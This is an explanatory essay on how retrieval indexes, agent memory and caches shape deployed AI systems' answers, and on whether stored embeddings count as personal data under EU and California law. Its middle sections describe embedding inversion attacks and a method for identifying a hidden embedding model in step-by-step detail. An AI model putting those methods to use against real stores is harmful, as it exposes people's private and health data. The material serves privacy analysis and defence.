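# Duties attached to retrieval stores and memory in deployed AI systems

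## How stored text changes what a model does

A large language model produces text from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and its prompt, the text that arrives with each request. In many deployed AI systems, software adds text to the prompt from a retrieval store, which is any collection of text kept outside the weights. The store may hold a company's documents, notes about individual users, past conversations or ready-made answers, and its contents shape the system's answers and actions. These contents often include personal data, outsiders can sometimes tamper with them, and they remain after a conversation ends. Whoever runs the store therefore has duties under data protection law and ordinary security practice, most of which start with knowing what the store contains and how that text reaches the model.

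In an invented example, Mara rents from a housing association that offers its tenants an AI assistant. She tells it that she needs a ground-floor flat after a back operation. Three weeks later she asks which flats are free, and the assistant lists the ground-floor ones first. It does this because the software has placed a line saved from her earlier message in the prompt, next to her new question. Nobody has retrained the model, and its weights are unchanged.

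In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the basic method its name, RAG, and measured how changing the stored text changes a model's answers. They built one index of Wikipedia from December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked the same model who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between those dates. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the index from the other year, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

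The part of that system that wrote the answers had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A current model could name many heads of government without looking them up, so the same swap would probably give a less clear result today. The old result is still a good guide to Mara's case because no training data described her back operation, so anything the assistant produces about it comes from her prompt or from the store.

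### From document to answer

The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Datenschutzrechtliche Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, describes the method stage by stage. Before anyone asks a question, the operator prepares its documents, which for a housing association might be the lettings policy, the repairs handbook and the list of vacancies. Software cuts each document into chunks, short passages that it can index and fetch separately. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Fixed-length chunks are simple to make but can separate a rule from its exception, so some operators have a language model divide the text by meaning. An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning, and the software stores the chunk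 and its embedding together in a vector database.

When Mara asks her question, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers. A search function, the retriever, finds the stored embeddings closest to it and adds the text of the matching chunks to her question. The model receives this enlarged prompt, which the software builds afresh each time, and writes an answer. The Datenschutzkonferenz notes that retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged, though the added text can heavily influence the output. The authorities also caution that logically related passages may not resemble each other. If the rule on medical priority is on page 3 and the definition it depends on is on page 40, the retriever may find only one of them.

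The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one pictures them as arrows:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of the arrow q. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. If both arrows have length 1, the denominator is 1 and the score is just q · d.

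Suppose embeddings had three numbers. Mara's question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), a chunk about flats for tenants with mobility problems has (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a chunk about bin collection has (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The scores are then:

- question and mobility chunk: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- question and bin chunk: 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48

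The retriever picks the mobility chunk. Real embeddings are longer. The search system in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) uses 384 numbers for each text, and it typically gives "weather India" and "India weather forecast" a similarity score of about 0.94.

### Finding the closest embeddings quickly

The simplest way to search is to compare the question with every stored embedding, but the work grows in proportion to the size of the collection, so large stores need a faster method. *HENN* (2025), which proposes an alternative, describes the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW) as one of the most widely used. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) introduced HNSW.

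The graph is arranged in layers, and the bottom one contains every embedding, each linked to some of its neighbours. When the software adds an embedding, it randomly chooses how many higher layers will also include it. The odds fall steeply with each layer, so the top layer holds only a few embeddings, with long links between them. A search starts in the top layer and moves to whichever linked embedding is closest to the question, repeating this until no link leads closer. It then drops one layer and continues from the same embedding over shorter links. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest embeddings it has found and returns the top few.

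The work of searching grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, so going from one million embeddings to ten million adds only a little work, while a plain search would need ten times as much. In exchange, the search is approximate and can return a good match but miss a better one, so a relevant chunk can be in the store and still not reach the model. The search also goes through each embedding to reach others, which makes removing one difficult. Deleted vectors may remain on disk, which is the subject of *Ghost Vectors* (2026).

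### Memory that the model writes

In the cases so far, the operator has chosen what goes into the store, but the model writes most of an agent's memory. This memory consists of notes, facts and summaries that an AI system keeps from one session to the next and reads back later. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from RAG, which mainly involves finding text, because memory also requires decisions about what to store, when to revise it, how to handle contradictions and how to delete.

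Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe the loop that memory software such as the open-source mem0 follows. When a new message arrives, the software uses embeddings to find related memories and gives them to a language model, together with the message and a few earlier ones (the last ten in mem0). The model then writes new memories, which may be single facts, corrections of older facts or summaries of a session. The software embeds and stores these memories, and later searches bring them back into prompts, where the model uses them to write further memories. When Ameur and colleagues ran the loop on a set of long test conversations, the model produced 967 of these derived memories from 2,795 turns of dialogue.

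Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts the loop into two equations. Without the terms for goals and outside feedback they read:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ)

At step t, the system has an input xₜ and a memory Mₜ. R reads the relevant part of the memory, the model π produces an answer or action aₜ, and U updates and tidies the memory for the next step. In Mara's case, the answers change because M changes, even though π stays fixed. Each answer also affects the next memory, which in turn affects the next answer, and Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps.

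Some systems use fixed rules to decide what to keep in memory, such as summarising after a set number of turns and deleting records after a set number of days. Others give the model tools for saving and searching and let it decide, and a few researchers train the model to manage its memory. Stored notes supply facts for answers, but they can also affect what an agent does. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe how a stored preference can silently set the options an agent uses when it calls another program. They also describe old summaries that override newer evidence because the search ranks them higher.

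### Six kinds of store

Du calls mixed stores the norm in production, and a single assistant may well have all of the following.

| Store | What it holds | How it affects a later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Document index | Chunks of the operator's documents, with their embeddings | The retriever adds the closest chunks to the prompt |
| Agent memory files | Facts, summaries and user profiles, mostly the model's own writing | The system retrieves them or loads them at the start of a session |
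| Saved chat history | Messages word for word | The system repeats recent turns in the prompt or searches older ones |
| Stored embeddings | Lists of numbers for chunks, memories or questions | They determine which text a search finds |
| Answer cache | Earlier questions with their embeddings and finished answers | The system returns an old answer without running the model |
| Prompt cache | Intermediate results from processing the start of a prompt | The model skips that part of the computation and writes a new answer |

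The two caches are easy to confuse. An answer cache, which engineers also call a semantic cache, saves money on questions that many people ask in slightly different words. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each entry holds an earlier question k, its embedding E(k) and the answer y. When a new question q comes in, the cache returns y if cos(E(k), E(q)) is at least a threshold τ. Otherwise the model writes an answer, which the cache stores. The web search system with 384-number embeddings sets τ at 0.90, so the two questions about Indian weather would share one answer. It keeps each entry for five minutes and only within one user's session. These limits are cautious, and the method doesn't require them. Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure both offer answer caches.

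Similar questions can have different answers. The embeddings of "Which ground-floor flats are free in May?" and the same question about June would probably be very close together, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, changing a condition moves an embedding only a little. With a document index, the model at least reads the retrieved text before it answers, whereas an answer cache sends the old reply straight to the user.

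A prompt cache stores intermediate values, not answers. The model computes these values, called keys and values, for each piece of text in a prompt and consults them while writing. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse them. OpenAI's documentation specifies that its cache holds these values and not the text itself, and that the model still generates a new response. For its newer models, the customer chooses a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, but OpenAI says it may keep entries longer, so the 12-hour setting is not a deadline for deletion. In *Prompt caching*, Anthropic gives lifetimes of five minutes or one hour, restarting at each use, and promises to delete entries promptly from working memory afterwards. Han and colleagues class such caches with the model's internal state, but the caches don't alter weights and cannot add a fact to a prompt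 that lacks it.

Weights are harder to govern than any of these stores. A stored note has an address, so an operator can find, read and change it. Training spreads a fact across many weights, and Ding and colleagues observe that nobody can delete it the way they would delete a row from a table. Han and colleagues compare three families and rate external stores best for tracing where information came from and for logging deletions, and memory inside the model worst. The Datenschutzkonferenz likewise considers it an advantage of RAG that an operator can easily update, delete and disclose what the vector database holds.

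That judgement fits the case the authorities had in mind, a set of reference documents prepared by the operator. It fits agent memory less well, because the model keeps writing new text from the old. Ding and colleagues note that even with plain documents, removing one from the index leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries. The separation between store and weights also depends on what the operator does later. If the housing association used its saved chats to fine-tune the model (train it further), information about Mara's operation could end up in the weights as well.

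### What becomes of one message

Mara wrote one sentence. Suppose the assistant saves its chats, keeps an agent memory and has an answer cache. A month later her sentence, or something made from it, exists in eight places:

1. **The message**, word for word, in the saved chat history.
2. **A chunk with its embedding**, in the index that makes old chats searchable. The embedding looks like meaningless numbers, but techniques exist for turning it back into text.
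3. **An extracted fact**, which the model wrote minutes after the message: "Mara needs a ground-floor flat."
4. **A weekly summary**, in which her recovery from back surgery appears next to a leaking tap and a question about rent.
5. **A profile entry**, which the model wrote from that summary and others: "Limited mobility, ground floor only."
6. **A cached answer**, stored with the question that prompted it, "Which ground-floor flats could I move to after my back operation?"
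7. **A log line**, in which the software recorded the request for its engineers, including the enlarged prompt.
8. **A nightly backup**, which contains all the others as they stood that night.

Where a system stores what a user tells it depends on the system's design. Ameur and colleagues trace how a user's new door code spreads through storage after she tells it to an assistant. When they read mem0's code, they found a second, unencrypted database that keeps raw messages and the history of each memory. An operator who knew only about the main store would miss it.

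The copies also come to differ in content. Du describes how repeated summarising drops details that occur only once, and Mara's profile no longer mentions the operation or hints that the problem might be temporary. The assistant may therefore keep leaving upper-floor flats out of its lists after she has recovered. If she then asks the association to remove what it holds about her back operation, a search for "back operation" will find neither the profile entry nor the extracted fact.

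## Deciding whether embeddings and memories are personal data

Data protection law applies to Mara's eight copies only if they are personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person (a human being, not a company). An operator has to check whether an item is about someone and whether anyone could work out who that is.

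Most memories are easy to check. "Mara needs a ground-floor flat" is personal data because it is about Mara, and the association knows from her account which tenant she is. It would still be personal data if a tenant number replaced her name, because the association also keeps the list of numbers. The sentence can be personal data even if a model wrote it or it is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that "any information" includes opinions and assessments, so a model's guess about a tenant probably counts too.

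Embeddings are harder to classify. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for example, turns a text into 1,536 numbers, and nobody can read a name in them. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that organisations that store only embeddings to hold less personal data may be keeping recoverable text. They describe a common assumption that embeddings are private by construction because they keep a text's meaning and discard its wording.

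Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The Court added in *Breyer* (2016) that a means does not count if the law forbids it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. So when someone holds only an embedding, whether it is personal data depends heavily on how hard it is to turn back into text.

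### From numbers back to text

The best-known method is Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced. The attacker has an embedding e and can send texts to the embedding model φ that produced it, as any paying customer of a commercial model can. The goal is to find the text whose own embedding lies closest to e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

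Nobody could try every possible text, so the attacker guesses and corrects:

1. **Guess.** Before the attack, the attacker embeds millions of ordinary passages and trains a small language model to write a passage from its embedding. Given e, this model writes a first guess.
2. **Embed the guess** with φ.
3. **Measure** how far the guess's embedding is from e, and in which direction.
4. **Correct.** A second model receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
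5. **Repeat** until the embeddings match or stop getting closer. A more thorough attacker works on several versions at once and keeps the closest.

Morris and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, which was recovered from its embedding in four guesses. The first guess had his name right but the wrong birth date and town, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession and scored 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was identical to the original.

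Most of Vec2Text's accuracy comes from revising its guess repeatedly. On 32-token passages (a token is a word or part of one), its first guess was never exactly right, but 50 rounds of revision, with several candidate versions kept at a time, recovered 92% of the passages exactly. The table lists this and other Vec2Text results.

| Embedding model | Texts | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
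| GTR-base, an open model (Morris and colleagues) | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 (Morris and colleagues) | Web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 (Morris and colleagues) | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (Elaasar and Lopes) | Health-related requests | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small (Elaasar and Lopes) | General requests | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
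| Mistral's mistral-embed (Elaasar and Lopes) | Health-related requests | 60–80 characters | 31.6% |

Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one version at a time, so their figures aren't an upper limit. Counting only exact matches also understates what leaks, because the reconstructions of the 81-token passages still shared most of their words with the originals.

If Mara wrote "I need a ground-floor flat because I have just had a back operation", her message has 67 characters, within the range Elaasar and Lopes tested. But I would not read the 47.4% as her risk, because the health-related texts were chatbot requests, and many may have shared easily guessed stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of...". The study also had no control to show how much the attacking model would have guessed without the embedding.

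Hospital notes are closer to what worries regulators. Morris and colleagues tested Vec2Text on the first 32 tokens of notes to which other researchers had added invented names. It recovered 89% of the full names from the embeddings, but only 26% of the excerpts exactly.

Such attacks require modest resources. Elaasar and Lopes trained their attack on text-embedding-3-small in about 62 hours on five graphics cards. Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million passages at $35 in 2023.

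### Attacks that need less

Vec2Text needs training on a large number of text and embedding pairs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares later methods that need fewer pairs or none. One of them, ZSInvert (2025), requires no training. A general language model writes a rough guess at the text, then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects it, and the attacker keeps the wording whose embedding is closest to the target. The attacker must still be able to query the embedding model.

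Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, also do without training data. Their attacker has a language model propose the text word by word and scores most candidates with a free embedding model on a local machine. A small share goes to the real embedding model. From those replies the attacker fits a matrix W that converts local embeddings into the real model's space, and refits it after each word:

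W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹ EᵀẼ

E holds the local embeddings of the texts sent so far, and Ẽ holds the real ones. I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps W from fitting noise. Each reconstruction took 2,180 queries on average, totalling about 14,000 tokens, which cost well under a cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote.

Zero2Text's reconstructions are less accurate than Vec2Text's best. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Zero2Text scored 26 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In one example with another embedding model, the original text described BACnet as a communication protocol used in building automation. The reconstruction had different wording but named BACnet and gave its purpose. In Mara's case, a reconstruction of that quality could reveal the operation. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language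 Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid the repeated queries that Zero2Text still needs, by rebuilding the text from the embedding alone.

Keeping the name of an embedding model secret may not protect an operator, because Raelijohn and colleagues found that search results can reveal it. Their attacker takes a public set of documents that the target system searches, indexes it with several candidate models, and sends the same queries to the target and each candidate. The attacker then rules out any candidate that returns a different set of documents from the target. Strange queries work well, including random letters and "Short answer only". The method assumes that the documents are public and the right model is among the candidates. A housing association's handbook and lettings policy are usually public, so an outsider could try this method on its assistant if the assistant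 shows which passages it retrieved.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither the name of the embedding model nor access to it. The method, vec2vec, learns to translate between a set of embeddings from the unknown model and a set made from different texts by a model the attacker controls. Training pushes translated embeddings to be indistinguishable from genuine ones, to return to their starting point when translated back, and to preserve the distances between them. The attacker then runs an ordinary inversion method on the translations. For the best pairs of models, the output revealed information about 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by a language model.

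### Where inversion fails

Length is the clearest limit on recovering text from embeddings. On unfamiliar passages of about 128 tokens, Vec2Text's word overlap with the original was between 52 and 65 out of 100, and Morris and colleagues did not test longer passages. A long chunk of the repairs handbook is hard to recover, but it contains no private information. An agent memory is typically one short sentence about one person, so this limit does little to protect it.

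The attack also recovers less when its training text differs in kind from the text it targets. When Kim and colleagues gave Vec2Text only 1,000 training pairs from a different kind of text, its ROUGE-L score against OpenAI's models was about 9. *Ghost Vectors* applies a ready-made version of Vec2Text to embeddings of deleted records. The attack recovered 25.5% of people's names from Wikipedia biographies but almost nothing from intensive-care notes. Such a failure need not be permanent, since Morris and colleagues succeeded on hospital notes.

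Translating embeddings between models requires a large number of them. vec2vec picked the right counterpart out of 8,192 for only 1% of texts when it had 10,000 embeddings from the unknown model, and for 81% when it had 50,000. It was also unreliable on patient records, where accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models.

Operators can add random noise to embeddings before storing them. In a test by Morris and colleagues, a small amount cut search quality by 2% and reduced an attack's reconstruction score to 13% of its former level, but they had not trained the attack to cope with noise. Zero2Text, an attack that adapts to each target, did about as well under the heaviest noise Kim and colleagues tried as an older method does on unprotected embeddings. Noise lowers the risk, but I don't think an operator could call its embeddings anonymous on this evidence.

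### Personal for whom?

In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, September 2025), the Court of Justice dealt with data that one party can link to a person but another perhaps cannot. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the SRB could link to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, sided with them, and the SRB went to court.

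The Court held that a personal opinion relates to its author, with no further analysis needed. It also held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not always personal data for everyone. It may fall outside the definition for a recipient like Deloitte if the recipient cannot identify the people, even by cross-checking other information. But the SRB's duty to tell people about the recipients of their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify those people when it collected the comments. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU bodies, whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's.

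The housing association holds Mara's text, her embedding and the account that connects them, so for the association the embedding is information about an identifiable tenant, even if nobody inverts it. This would still be true if the association deleted the text and kept the embedding under her account number. The Datenschutzkonferenz reaches a compatible conclusion about the usual vector database, which stores chunks and embeddings together. Operators need a legal basis for storing personal data there, and people's rights of access, correction and erasure apply to it.

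Suppose an outside company hosts the index and receives only embeddings with random record numbers. Deloitte could read every comment but lacked the names, whereas the host cannot read the embeddings but might invert one and recover text that contains the name. Whether the data is personal for the host therefore depends on facts such as the length of the texts, its access to the embedding model and what else it stores. Even if the data is not personal for the host, it is still personal for the association, which has the duties that come with sending out personal data.

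### California's wording

Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The list doesn't mention embeddings, but it is only illustrative, and an encrypted file is no easier to read than an embedding. An assistant that can repeat Mara's notes fits the last example well.

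Under the clause, an embedding is personal information only if its content can reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or household. The Act exempts deidentified data only if nobody could reasonably use it to infer information about a particular consumer and the business publicly promises not to reidentify it. Because the Act covers for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, it is more likely to apply to a large commercial landlord than to a non-profit association.

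### Proposed changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that this went beyond the Court's case law and would narrow the concept of personal data. The proposal would help the index host but not the association, which can identify Mara under either wording. It needs the agreement of Parliament and Council, so a host that wants to rely on it has to check which text is in force.

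Guidance on anonymisation is also under revision. In December 2025, the EDPB consulted interested groups on how to take account of *EDPS v SRB*. The standard reference had been a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor. Its test is whether someone can still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer facts about them. Any final EDPB guidance would take precedence over that opinion in practice.

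### Could embeddings alone be anonymous?

The argument for anonymity is strongest for a host that holds 10,000 embeddings of long passages, identified only by random numbers. The host has no text, account data or access to the embedding model, and its contract forbids inversion. Based on the published figures, it would recover very little, and after *EDPS v SRB* it could reasonably argue that the data is not personal in its hands.

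Few real hosts look like this. Many vector databases store the chunk or a link to it beside the embedding. They often store a user number too, so that the assistant retrieves Mara's notes only for Mara. The host can use that number to group her memories, and if one of them reveals her name, the host can link the rest to her. If the embedding model is commercial, the host can buy access to it. The host's collection may also grow from 10,000 embeddings to 50,000 in a few months.

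The host may be able to tell what a memory is about without reconstructing its text. Jha and colleagues embedded patient records and a list of 2,673 disease descriptions with the same model, then found the ten descriptions closest to each record. Depending on the model, at least one of the ten was correct for 76% to 100% of records. Someone with access to the association's embedding model could similarly embed "recovering from surgery" and see which tenants' memories are closest.

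A diagnosis without a name doesn't identify anyone, so this test alone does not prove that the embeddings are personal data for the host, but it does refute the claim that they are harmless numbers. The embeddings look weak under the 2014 criteria, since a user number links the records and a simple search supports inferences. I conclude that an operator should treat embeddings of personal text as personal data everywhere, and that a host claiming otherwise should have to show a failed inversion attempt on a realistic sample. Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention periods suited to the source text, which is sensible even where the legal status is unsettled.

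### The decision for Mara's copies

Some of her copies are also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The Court held in 2022 (C-184/20) that information can fall under the stricter rules even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. Her need for a ground-floor flat points to a physical condition when read with the rest of her record, though on its own it could have other explanations.

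| Copy | Decision for the association | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Personal, health data | It mentions her operation and sits under her account |
| Chunk with its embedding | Personal, health data, both parts | The association can link each part to her |
| Extracted fact | Personal, best treated as health data | It names her and suggests a physical condition |
| Weekly summary | Personal, health data | It describes her recovery from surgery |
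| Profile entry | Personal, health data | "Limited mobility" describes her health |
| Cached answer | Personal, health data, while anyone can link the question to her | The chat history and the log contain the same question |
| Log line | Personal, health data | It contains her request and the notes added to it |
| Backup | Personal, health data | It contains all the other copies |

Only the cached answer could plausibly stop being personal data. The question stored with it, "Which ground-floor flats could I move to after my back operation?", contains no name. If the cache kept no user number and the association had removed the matching chat, log and backup entries, the question might no longer identify anyone. It would still identify the tenant in a small building where only one has recently come home from hospital.

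## Working out who is responsible and what the law requires

All eight of Mara's copies are personal data, so someone must be responsible for each. Under the GDPR that is mainly the controller, the party that decides why and how personal data is used. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has fewer duties. The housing association is the obvious controller, but it may rent the model from one company, the memory software from another and the vector database from a third. The closest rulings from the Court of Justice concern search engines, which also copy text into an index and retrieve it in response to queries.

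### What the Court decided about search engines

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but upheld the one against Google. Google objected that its software treats all web pages alike and does not pick out personal data. In *Google Spain* (C-131/12, 2014), the EU Court of Justice held that collecting, indexing and displaying pages that contain personal data still counts as processing that data. It also held that Google is the controller of that processing because it decides the purposes and means.

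Google could not rely on the newspaper's good reasons for printing the notices. A list of results for someone's name gives any searcher a structured overview of that person's life that would otherwise be hard to put together, so the index intrudes on privacy separately from the pages it links to. Google could therefore be required to remove a link from the results for a name even though the newspaper lawfully kept the page online.

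In *GC and Others* (C-136/17, 2019), four people wanted Google to remove links to sensitive data about them, including reports of one man's conviction for sexual offences against children. The Court held that the GDPR's restrictions on sensitive data also apply to search engines, but only once someone asks for a link to be removed. The operator may then keep the link only if the public's freedom of information strictly requires it. If it keeps links to old criminal proceedings, it must arrange the results so that the current legal position comes first.

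On the same day, the Court ruled in *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17) on where Google must remove links. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 for removing links only from its European sites. The Court held that EU law does not require worldwide removal. Google must remove the links from its versions for all member states and, where necessary, seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through other versions. National authorities may still order worldwide removal after weighing the interests involved.

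In *TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20, 2022), two people connected with a group of investment companies complained about links to critical articles that they called false. The Court held that a person who wants a link removed must show that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they do not have to sue the publisher first. The search engine operator does not have to investigate. If the evidence leaves doubt, the operator may keep the link, but it must warn searchers about any legal proceedings it knows of over the article's accuracy.

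### How far a private index resembles a search engine

The Court's separation of index and source fits the association's case well. The association may have a lawful reason to keep a file on a dispute between Mara and a neighbour. But once it copies that file into the assistant's index, any employee with access can ask which tenants complain most and get a written answer, so the association needs a separate justification for the index. The assistant can also give a more complete overview than the one that worried the Court, because the model combines the passages and nobody has to open them one by one.

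The association cannot rely on the rule that lets a search engine wait for complaints. The Court based that rule on the fact that a search engine refers people to pages that others have published. The association chooses its own documents and decides that its assistant should remember what tenants tell it. It therefore needs a legal basis, and a further condition for health data, before the software stores Mara's message. *Russmedia* (C-492/23, December 2025) supports this reading, because the Court required an online marketplace to identify adverts containing sensitive data before publishing them, even though its users had written the adverts.

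Freedom of information also counts for much less here, because the public has no interest in knowing about Mara's back operation. The association therefore cannot use the argument that lets a search engine keep some links. It may have other grounds for refusing erasure, such as a legal duty to keep certain records or a pending court claim.

Removing a link from the results for one name would be a weak remedy in a vector index. A question about tenants recovering from surgery can retrieve Mara's chunk without mentioning her, so a filter on her name would leave the data in use. The association also cannot limit her request to data held in Europe, because the GDPR applies to an organisation established in the EU wherever its servers are. Her request therefore covers a copy in an American data centre.

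Agent memory has no separate publisher. The assistant wrote "Limited mobility, ground floor only", and the association is responsible for writing the entry as well as indexing it. The burden of proof from *TU and RE* fits this situation badly, because Google knew nothing about the facts in the articles, whereas the association holds the message that the profile entry came from. The GDPR also requires a controller to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate and to be able to show that it complies. Mara should therefore have to do little more than point out that she has recovered.

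### The German authorities on RAG

The Datenschutzkonferenz applied the GDPR's principles to RAG one at a time in its October 2025 guidance. It assumed that a single controller runs the whole system on its own premises.

On accuracy, the authorities expect retrieval to reduce invented answers but not eliminate them. The controller must regularly check that its documents are complete and current. The software should remove page numbers and headers before splitting a document into chunks, and each chunk should make sense by itself. For German documents, the embedding model should be trained on German text. Even when a retrieved chunk is correct, some models can answer from their training instead if the two conflict. An instruction to answer only from the sources may help. The authorities are sceptical about web search, which they think usually fails the checks a controller must make on whether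 outside sources are lawful, suitable and accurate.

RAG only partly improves transparency. A record of the chunks behind an answer shows what the model received, but not how it used them to produce the answer. Nobody can explain why a chunk received its particular embedding either. The authorities also advise against using documents from unknown sources, because the controller must inform people about the use of their data.

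RAG can protect confidentiality better than a model on its own, because a database can limit which records each employee sees and keep departments' records separate, while nobody can set a model's weights to reveal a fact to one user and withhold it from another. The authorities accept that a RAG system that meets the legal requirements may process even health data, as long as nobody trains the model on it. Because the documents supply the facts, a smaller model may be good enough, and the controller might then run it in house instead of sending tenants' data to an online provider.

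The same access roles can enforce purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for an incompatible one. For example, an employee who handles repairs would have a role that gives access only to repair records. The controller must also check whether indexing a document still serves the purpose it collected the data for, since embedding prepares the text for a language model and makes it searchable by meaning.

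The authorities also warn that the model may link retrieved data with information about the same person in its weights. Suppose the training data included a local newspaper report that Mara had hurt her back at work. Given the note about her operation, the model could connect the two and treat a temporary problem as a permanent one. The answer might show no sign of the link. The Datenschutzkonferenz tells controllers to look for effective measures when they design the system, but it offers no specific remedy. An operator that doesn't know what the model learned will struggle to find one.

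Minimisation is simpler because the controller can choose which documents to index, remove personal data that the assistant doesn't need, and delete individual entries when their retention period ends. These steps don't reduce the personal data already in the model, although a smaller model may have memorised less.

The controller's legal basis must cover embedding the documents as well as storing them. A model that was trained unlawfully remains so inside a RAG system, and the authorities set a high bar for using it. They cite the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, under which an organisation that deploys someone else's model should assess whether the developer broke the law. Retrieval can still strengthen the legal case for using an assistant. A controller that relies on its legitimate interests must weigh them against those of the people concerned, and RAG may count as a safeguard in that balance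 if it goes beyond what the law already requires.

People's rights over their data apply to the prompt, the output, the reference documents and the vector database, whether or not the model itself contains personal data. The authorities consider the problem of applying these rights inside the model largely unsolved. They do not discuss agent memory, caches or backups, but these stores are not exempt, because the rights apply to personal data wherever it is.

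### Guidance on an agent's memory

Unlike the German guidance, the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) deals with systems that write their own notes. It separates the memory an agent works with from the logs its operator uses to supervise it, and warns that the logs can turn into surveillance of users.

The working memory may contain rules for the whole organisation, information for one activity, details of a single case and preferences of one user. Some operators put all this into one repository and leave the agent to pick out what it needs. Others give every activity, case and user a separate compartment. The AEPD leaves the degree of separation to the controller but wants it to keep at least the different activities apart. In its example, the agent should not be able to find a user's login details when a different task requires a login.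 By the same reasoning, what Mara says while looking for a flat should not be available when the assistant deals with rent arrears.

The AEPD also wants controllers to be able to exclude a user's memory from certain steps, such as choosing tools or making a final decision, so that personal preferences don't override the organisation's policies. It recommends strict retention periods for each category of data and each component, and automatic expiry of unused or outdated entries. Where an agent stores past complaints to handle later ones better, the controller should ask whether the agent needs the complainants' personal data. For some tasks, users or the organisation should be able to switch off lasting memory, and a prompt telling the model to ignore what it has stored does not count.

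When several activities share a component, such as a language model, its logs could bring together everything the organisation does with a person's data. The AEPD advises keeping only the origin and type of each request in those logs, and recording the content, if at all, in a separate log for each activity.

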